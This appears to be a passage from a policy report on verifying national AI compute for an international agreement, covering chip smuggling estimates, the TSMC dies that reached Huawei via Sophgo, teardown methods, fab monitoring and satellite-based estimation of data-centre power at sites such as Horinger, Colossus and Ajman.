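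New criminal cases have been smaller. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over 130 Nvidia B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October, American authorities arrested a Californian accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the Supermicro price, those servers would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

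With the detection rate fixed at 25 per cent, each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimated total. That is a mistake if the model had already allowed for chips like these. In that case, these 17,000 chips should move from the unseen part of the estimate to the seen part, and the detection rate should rise a little. Only a case larger or smaller than the model predicted should change the total by much. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in the Supermicro case instead makes a large existing entry more credible.

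Failed shipments do not count towards the total. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that Malaysia seized 72 server units there in June, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second interception. More seizures could mean more smuggling or better policing.

Counting smuggled chips inside China has become harder because some H200s now enter legally. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. If Beijing let the stored chips in, legal imports almost as large as Epoch AI's whole estimate could arrive at once. Some grey-market chips may also leave China, since WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia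 Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies offering restricted chips to Russian buyers.

### Measuring the detection rate

Investigators can sometimes estimate what they missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose customs officers find 20 smuggling rings and journalists separately find 15, with five rings on both lists. The journalists' list contains a quarter of the rings that customs found. If it also contains a quarter of all rings, the total is 15 ÷ 0.25 = 60. The two searches together found 30, so half would remain undetected. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

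The searches for chip smuggling are not independent, because reporters read indictments, officials read newspapers, and both notice large schemes more easily than small ones. The two lists therefore overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimated total is too low. In the example, if ten rings had appeared on both lists because reporters were following court cases, the estimate would have fallen from 60 to 30.

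An agreement could produce better data by having inspectors audit randomly chosen chip buyers, including ones nobody suspected. If they audited 200 of 2,000 buyers and found six violators, the estimated total would be around 60, though with only six cases the true number could easily be half or twice that. Checking how many of the six were already suspects would give a first measurement of how often ordinary methods detect violators. Random audits would miss buyers not on the list of 2,000, and a state smuggling for itself would try to keep its buyers off that list.

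### Using the estimate to judge a chip limit

Suppose a treaty capped each party at 2 million H100-equivalents and China declared 1.36 million, which is about what ChinaTalk estimates for its legal imports and domestic production. China could then hold another 640,000 without breaking the limit. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, so the odds that China had broken the limit would be about even. Given the estimate's tenfold range, China's true holdings could be anywhere from 1.56 million to 3.36 million.

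No government could responsibly accuse another of a breach on that basis. China could reply that no witness, document or inspector has identified most of the chips in the alleged excess. The other parties would do better to present the known cases, ask for an explanation of each and use the estimate to decide how many inspections to demand. The estimate could settle whether China had complied only if the cap were far from the disputed range. With a cap of 5 million, for example, even the highest figure would leave China in compliance.

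## Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC: tracing chips made for a sanctioned buyer

The smuggling estimates cover finished processors, but a buyer can also get round a ban by having chips made to order through another company. In the largest known case, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's biggest contract chipmaker, produced two to three million dies that apparently went to Huawei, a Chinese technology group. A die is the piece of silicon inside a chip that does the computing. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024, at least nine months after the orders began, a laboratory exposed the supply by taking apart a Huawei product.

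### What a teardown shows

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells chip analyses, did the teardown. heise's *Surprise* reports that the firm bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down the processor, apparently an Ascend 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) relied on people familiar with the teardown because TechInsights' report was not public.

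A teardown works inwards from the casing.

1. **Package.** The analyst photographs the casing, which often carries a code for the week of assembly, then opens it and counts the dies and memory stacks.
2. **Die markings.** Under a microscope, the silicon may show a part name, the designer's initials and a year. The year normally refers to the design.
3. **Process features.** The analyst cuts through the die, measures the transistors, wiring layers and memory cells, and compares them with samples from known factories. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* did this for an older Huawei chip and identified a particular TSMC process, N7+.
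4. **Likely date.** The factory must have made the die after the design was finished and before the package was assembled. A design year of 2021 and an assembly code from May 2024 would leave a window of about three years.

A die's process features are the best evidence of who made it. Before the TechInsights finding, an enthusiast had published photographs of a 910B die, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* attributed it to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. The photographs showed that the 910B had fewer cores than the older 910, but the number of cores is part of the design, and either TSMC or SMIC could have manufactured that design.

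SMIC may have made some 910Bs. But *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained examples of the 910B and its successor, the 910C, and that every one contained TSMC dies. If ten randomly chosen processors all had TSMC dies, one could be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of all those produced did. These samples were not random, though, because they were whichever processors people outside Huawei managed to get.

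TechInsights (2025) released its analysis of the 910C only to paying subscribers. Another government could buy the analysis, but it would do better to buy a processor and repeat the work, so that it doesn't have to trust a Canadian company. Grinding down a processor destroys it, so a laboratory preparing evidence for a dispute should keep several other processors intact.

### From the die to Sophgo

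TSMC's own records linked the die to the customer who ordered it, since a die does not carry the customer's name. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2024) that TSMC discovered on October 11 that chips made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to the customer and told the American and Taiwanese authorities. The teardown became public eleven days later, but Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) places the suspension after TechInsights' finding, so the laboratory probably made the discovery before TSMC did. *TSMC says it will take ‘prompt action to ensure compliance’* (Lim, 2024) notes that by October 18 there were also reports of an American inquiry into TSMC's possible work for Huawei.

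The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, Sophgo had ordered a chip that "matched" the one in the teardown. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

Public information about Sophgo wrongly suggested that a link with Huawei was unlikely. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes Sophgo as a designer of AI chips for jobs such as video analysis, reportedly co-founded by the head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. heise reasonably thought a link would be surprising, because Bitmain depended on TSMC and had a lot to lose. Taiwan's economy ministry said the customer was already a TSMC client before the 2020 cut-off, so it did not look like a shell company set up to get chips for Huawei either.

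Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. This could be literally true if Sophgo placed the orders, or if TSMC made the dies before the cut-off and Huawei stored them. A teardown rules out old stock only if the design is newer than the cut-off. TSMC's order records would settle when the dies were made, but only if TSMC released them.

### Two million dies or three million?

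The published counts are fairly close. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites government officials for a figure of more than two million (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). SemiAnalysis estimates over 2.9 million (The Decoder, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). Lennart Heim told Reuters the figure was around three million (*Taiwan Semi could face more than $1 billion in US penalty*).

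SemiAnalysis also says that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers, the discs from which factories cut dies, through Sophgo. That allows a rough check. Epoch AI gives the area of a 910C die as about 665 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80. Suppose TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer and 72 per cent of the dies worked:

($500,000,000 ÷ $10,000) × 80 × 0.72 ≈ 2.9 million dies.

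A price of $12,000 and a yield of 60 per cent would give two million, while $8,000 and 80 per cent would give four million. The $500 million is therefore consistent with all the published counts and cannot be used to choose between them. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), used the $500 million figure in an August letter to the Commerce Department, but his footnote cites SemiAnalysis, so it is not an official finding.

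The 910C contains two dies and has about 80 per cent of an H100's peak speed. If Huawei could package all 2.9 million dies in pairs, it would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

The stockpile also makes Huawei's sales a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 AI processors in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Even at two dies per processor, the two years would require 2.6 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have covered both without any from SMIC. Other estimates for 2025 are lower. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) quotes a Mizuho analyst's figure of 700,000, and US officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000. The officials' estimate may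 have left out processors built from stored dies.

### The American response, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending AI chips to China if they were made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes (a smaller number means a newer process). In January 2025 the department blacklisted Sophgo and issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.

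Before the rule, Moolenaar writes, a customer could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. The rule required foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applied. The exceptions included chips from designers on an approved list and some chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors. The House Select Committee on China objected in a 2026 report that designers can stay just under the transistor limit and still exceed the limits on performance.

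The penalty has taken longer. Commerce can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, so $500 million of wafers could lead to a $1 billion fine. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that TSMC "is being fined" this amount, but Moolenaar still called it a potential penalty in his August 2026 letter. TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it has cooperated with the authorities since October 2024.

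The rule of November 19, 2026 narrowed the exceptions for designers that are not approved or authorised, according to Morrison Foerster. Foundries can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The pause threatens the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars, most of which are unrelated to AI training. The rule therefore raises many false alarms, although a designer can clear itself by proving what its chip does.

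### Factories around Shenzhen and Shanghai

Huawei will need other suppliers now that TSMC has cut off Sophgo. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, that Huawei was building chip factories under other companies' names. In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one and that the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure ran the others. Reports about such sites often conflate three findings that need different evidence.

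| Finding | Public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A building exists | Satellite images of Guanlan | Which tools are inside and what they make |
| A company is linked to Huawei | Company registers, shared staff or addresses | Who directs the work, if a city fund or another firm holds the shares |
| A factory makes a given number of chips | Estimates from equipment and capacity | The yield, and the share of wafers used for AI chips |

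Equipment purchases are most useful for estimating capacity. The House committee reports that China spent $38 billion on products and services from the main foreign toolmakers in 2024. China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the second most advanced type for printing circuits, rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. These totals show that the country was adding capacity, but not which factory received each machine. Verification visits need Chinese permission, which can take weeks or months, and visitors are escorted. Even an accurate list of machines can go out of date, because Chinese factories have reportedly upgraded older machines with second-hand parts.

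Investigators can identify the factory from illegal sales, but usually late. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes a settlement over 56 shipments to SMIC of tools worth about $126 million in total. The evidence came earlier for Huali Microelectronics in Shanghai, when Reuters reported that the company was preparing a 7-nanometre production line but could not identify the suppliers. The House committee fears that the plant may have all the tools it needs by the time governments agree to restrict it.

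Turning capacity into a number of chips takes more guesswork, because satellite images don't show what share of the wafers are for AI chips or how many of the dies work. Suppose a factory processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 80 dies, or 19.2 million dies a year. It supplies about 1.2 million working AI dies a year if a fifth of the wafers are for AI chips and 30 per cent of the dies work, but 5.8 million if those shares are half and 60 per cent.

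Experts disagree about SMIC for much the same reason. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its capacity for them. The House committee says SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. The SemiAnalysis figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

### Is production the easiest stage to watch?

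Many proposals for AI agreements assume that chip production is concentrated enough to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need, and only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex.

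Sophgo's orders passed through the bottleneck at TSMC without being stopped. One reason is that even a single company can be hard to monitor. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. TSMC also says that a foundry has a limited view of who uses its customers' chips and may be unable to verify some performance features independently.

That defence is only partly convincing. TSMC makes chips from the customer's layout, so it knew how large the dies were and how many it was making. Half a billion dollars' worth was a lot for a designer of video-analysis chips, and TSMC could have asked Sophgo who was buying them. When the news broke, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei could not have passed off such a complex design as an intermediary's own. Huawei presumably managed it because Sophgo did design AI chips.

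Still, the case is weaker evidence against production monitoring than it first appears. The export rules required TSMC to judge who its customer was, and TSMC got this wrong. Under a treaty that counted all AI dies, inspectors would not have needed to identify the customer. TSMC would have declared nearly three million dies and where it had sent them. Inspectors would have looked for the dies at the packaging plant and then in data centres, and any they could not find would have left a gap in the accounts.

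An outsider could not have done this, because TSMC does not publish its order book. But outsiders can buy products and take them apart. Under a treaty, finding a single AI chip from a factory that had declared it made none would contradict the declaration. The product has to be on sale first, though, so a teardown will nearly always come after production.

The concentration argument is harder to apply to Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, to depend much more heavily on SMIC. The chip's dies are only about 400 square millimetres, so about 140 fit on a wafer instead of 80. A factory's owner could evade a limit just by understating how many of its wafers are for AI chips, without hiding the factory, and inspectors would need access to SMIC's records to find out.

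Counting memory may give a better estimate of how many processors Huawei can make than counting dies. SemiAnalysis considers memory the tighter constraint, and the House committee says China's main memory maker has not yet mass-produced high-bandwidth memory. If each processor needed eight stacks, eight million stacks would allow at most a million processors, however many dies Huawei had stored. But Notebookcheck mentions smuggled Samsung and SK Hynix products alongside the TSMC dies. The Ascend 950 also uses memory of Huawei's own design, and once Chinese plants can make such memory in quantity, sales by the three big suppliers will no longer set an upper limit on Huawei's processor output.

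## Finding data centres with satellite images and public records

Large numbers of AI chips, however they were obtained, need a building with a lot of power and cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images. If a data centre's location is known, an analyst can usually estimate its power capacity from high-resolution images to within a factor of about 1.4. Estimates of the number of chips are less certain. Finding a data centre that nobody has mentioned publicly is much harder, especially if it is small.

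### What shows from above

The main hall of an AI data centre is a very large building with a flat, often white roof, so it can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation outside the hall to tell the two apart. A 2026 study by a trained imagery analyst, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, adds the gas turbines that some sites use for their main power supply. The table draws on both sources.

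| Feature | Appearance | Evidence it gives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers and chillers | Boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the hall. Towers have a few very large fans, air-cooled chillers many small ones | How much heat the site can remove, and so how much power it can use | Standard Amazon halls have no obvious fans outside |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain boxes without fans, along the edge of the hall | The planned power capacity | The largest sites often install much less backup than their full load |
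| Substation | In the United States, an open grey slab with boxes and cables. In China and the Gulf, often a building | How much power the grid can deliver | It may serve a neighbour |
| Gas turbines | Exhaust stacks that look round from above | How much power the site generates | The power plant may be miles away |

Most of these features are recognisable when each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller. A recent image that sharp costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs.

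Permits provide some of the details missing from satellite images. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit states how many there will be and how large they are.

Epoch AI usually starts its searches with a written source, such as a news report. For example, The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, but Epoch AI did not know exactly where. Its researchers looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

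### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to its power. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power supplied to the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the peak demand of the whole facility, Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

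At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

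That is a close match, but Epoch AI has found a true cooling capacity to compare with at only two sites. At sites with some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI had also tuned the model using those reference values, so it may well be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power has an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

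Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it treated the site's air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The mistake was noticeable because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

It is safer to estimate a data centre's power capacity from several sources than from one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of the capacity and its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

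The last step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network. Analysts rarely know which chips a data centre contains, so Epoch AI infers the chip model from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

### Working through Huawei's Horinger campus

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia.

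1. **Choose the buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey halls. The halls in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That leaves four finished halls, two in the west zone and two in the south.
2. **Estimate the power.** The cooling model gives the four halls 286 megawatts of IT power.
3. **Allow for empty racks.** Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its directory entry for the site, multiplies capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone: 286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts.
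4. **Leave out halls that are not running.** Three halls show signs of operation and account for about 170 megawatts.
5. **Infer the chips.** Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month lag, suggest about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
6. **Convert to H100-equivalents.** A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs supply about 80,000. With the 910Bs, the total is 81,000, and the 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000.

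The signs of operation in step 4 are subtle. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have coloured "ghosts", because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Cars parked outside one hall are further evidence.

Images cannot supply the weakest inputs. The 76 per cent figure comes from a report about the whole zone and might be wrong for Huawei's halls. The assumption about which chips are installed matters even more. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts another Chinese site at 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but at only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's slower H20s. The same power would supply more than 100,000 H100s.

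Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's estimated sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would account for about 12 per cent of them, which is plausible for one of China's largest AI sites. The check isn't independent, though, because they had relied partly on the same sales estimates when deciding which chips to assume the site used.

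Workers began clearing land for the campus in October 2023, and the first hall was running by June 11, 2025, so an outsider had 20 months to notice the construction. But the hall was already structurally complete in an image from February 24, so its chips could have started work at any point in the next three and a half months. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its 19,000 H100-equivalents would complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 15 days, well within that period.

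### Checking announcements at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check what two companies had told the public or their regulators. In October 2024 Khazna, a Gulf data-centre company, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. It said construction had started and the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which supports the claim about construction.

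The next claim was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations. Images from late May and June show them still covering the foundation layer, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. According to the study, Khazna may mean something else by "steel structures". By April the company had also moved the completion of its first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

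Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, in spring 2025. According to the study, only 15 were permitted, and the excess was a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12. The study's argument that a satellite image could also have revealed the excess turbines seems right, since they stood in the open.

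The power estimate for Colossus was less precise. The local utility had stated that one large substation had a capacity of 150 megawatts. A new substation on the site was about the same size, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and this matched the utility's plans. But the study's estimate from the cooling equipment was only a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

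Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking compute, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. The two positions are similar, since the federation's study calls images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or monitoring activity inside finished ones. The Horinger estimates suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, but the fourfold range for compute supports their doubts about chips.

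Thermal images may eventually provide better evidence of activity. SatVu, which sells them, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can resolve details of about 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to be sharp enough to show useful heat patterns on buildings, but did not test it.

### Epoch AI's coverage and the gap in China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 of the largest American data centres in November 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that these sites held 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten give this figure as 15 per cent of 20.2 million chips, but the estimate was a share of compute, and some chips supply far more compute than others.

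Coverage has since tripled. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts it at roughly 27 per cent in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent across 86 sites for September. The estimate for December 3 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide because the compute at each site and the world total are both estimates. Epoch AI's *data centers* lists 99 sites in its latest count, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

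Investigators can name the owners of more chips than they can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it could attribute 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners and leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. An investigator who knows the owner knows whom to ask, but may still not know which site holds the chips, because a cloud company may have dozens.

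China is the obvious gap in Epoch AI's data. In September, only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, attributes to what open sources can verify. Epoch AI has since searched China's main data-centre hubs more broadly. Cottier and Bye name two sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Together with Horinger and Zhangbei, they would supply about 280,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about ten times as many, 2.8 million, but that total includes chips rented abroad.

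Documents reveal many more Chinese sites than images do. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, used Chinese-language sources to identify 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, two of them abroad. An analyst at a government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. The two counts have different dates and possibly different definitions, so comparing them doesn't show what share of the sites the search found. Of the 207 sites, 101 had only been announced, and the Xinjiang approvals show how long such plans can remain unbuilt.

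In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) say their commercial model tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. These figures cover data centres generally, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. They also report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Outsiders would struggle to show that a national declaration was false when estimates vary this much.

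Foreign operators may have some of the missing information. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The US government could in principle ask those companies what is in the buildings, but it would have no such source for a site that a Chinese company runs in China.

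### Why small sites are hard to see

The best-known test of satellite detection was small. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

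Four misses are not much evidence, because a program that detected half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is not conclusive either. If the sample had 20 such sites, the true detection rate could be as low as 86 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis, and that someone who tried harder might find smaller sites.

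Their stronger argument is that the smaller a site is, the more its cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary building. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling | Where else the same equipment is common | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 29 |
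| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 289 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings | About 2,900 |

A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A large array of cooling towers beside such a small hall is therefore suspicious. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

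Electricity use is also less distinctive for smaller data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Outsiders also rarely have access to utility records.

The 10-megawatt limit also allows different amounts of compute in different countries. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents for each megawatt of IT power, while Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, has about 480. A 10-megawatt site could hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents with the newer American chips but fewer than 5,000 with Huawei's. As Chinese chips improve, a site there just too small to detect will hold more compute.

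Some large sites are difficult to recognise even though nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon hall, with no obvious fans outside, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. For now, a lack of visible cooling does not prove that a building holds no AI chips.

Deliberate concealment raises the size at which detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they consider this range very uncertain and a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, so these sites are probably a minor concern.

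### Government control over commercial images

Outsiders can only analyse the satellite images that companies are allowed to sell. The US government licenses American imagery companies and can order them to limit what they collect or sell for reasons of national security or foreign policy. A 1996 law also bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign sellers. Until 2020, regulators set this limit at two metres per pixel, which was sharp enough for an analyst to see a data hall but not to count the fans on its roof.

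Access to satellite images can also end suddenly. In March 2025 the US government briefly cut Ukraine off from commercial images it had been receiving through a US programme. The main supplier was Maxar, now Vantor, which is also one of Epoch AI's sources.

A delay of a few weeks in releasing satellite images of data centres would do little harm, since a large site takes a year or more to build. An indefinite refusal to release them would be much worse. Investigators could turn to Airbus, a European supplier, or to Sentinel-2, but Sentinel-2's images are too coarse for the cooling model. A government is most likely to restrict images of its own sensitive sites or those of its allies, which may be the sites that another party wants to check. An agreement could require the parties not to restrict commercial images of declared data centres.

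### Checking a declared site and searching for a hidden one

Suppose a party declares that the four halls at Horinger have 150 megawatts of IT power. The cooling model's estimate of 286 megawatts is 1.9 times as much, well beyond the usual error. Any government can buy the same images and repeat the count. If the party declared 220 megawatts instead, the ratio would be 1.3, and the estimate would not be grounds for questioning the declaration.

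False alarms would still be common. Epoch AI estimates that one in five power figures is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. If those errors are equally likely to be high or low, about ten of every 100 honestly declared sites would appear to have more than 1.4 times their declared power. The accused party could also say it had installed spare cooling for later. An image can justify an inspection, but only the inspection would show whether the extra chips exist. Images would not help if a party declared its buildings accurately but lied about which chips were inside.

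Searching a whole country for an undeclared site would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so imaging the whole country once would cost about $144 million even at the lowest price. Analysts could save money by concentrating on land near major power lines, but they would still need to examine a huge number of ordinary buildings. Data centres would also be harder to spot than the missile silos that researchers have found by scanning images of Chinese desert, because those silos stand in regular patterns on empty land, while data centres look like warehouses.

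Investigators use news, permits and company statements to decide where to look, so they mostly find sites that somebody has already written about. This works well in Ohio or Texas. A secret government site would produce few such documents, so not finding one on Epoch AI's list of data centres would be weak evidence that none exists.

Even the US government lacks complete data on the data centres in its own country. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, the US energy statistics agency proposed an annual survey of data centres of one megawatt or more, to replace estimates of their power use with figures for each facility. The survey would have about 1,400 respondents. An agreement could require every party to submit similar data. Satellite images could help check the data for large sites, but an inspector would have to visit sites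 as small as one megawatt.

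## DeepSeek-V3: checking a developer's account of a training run

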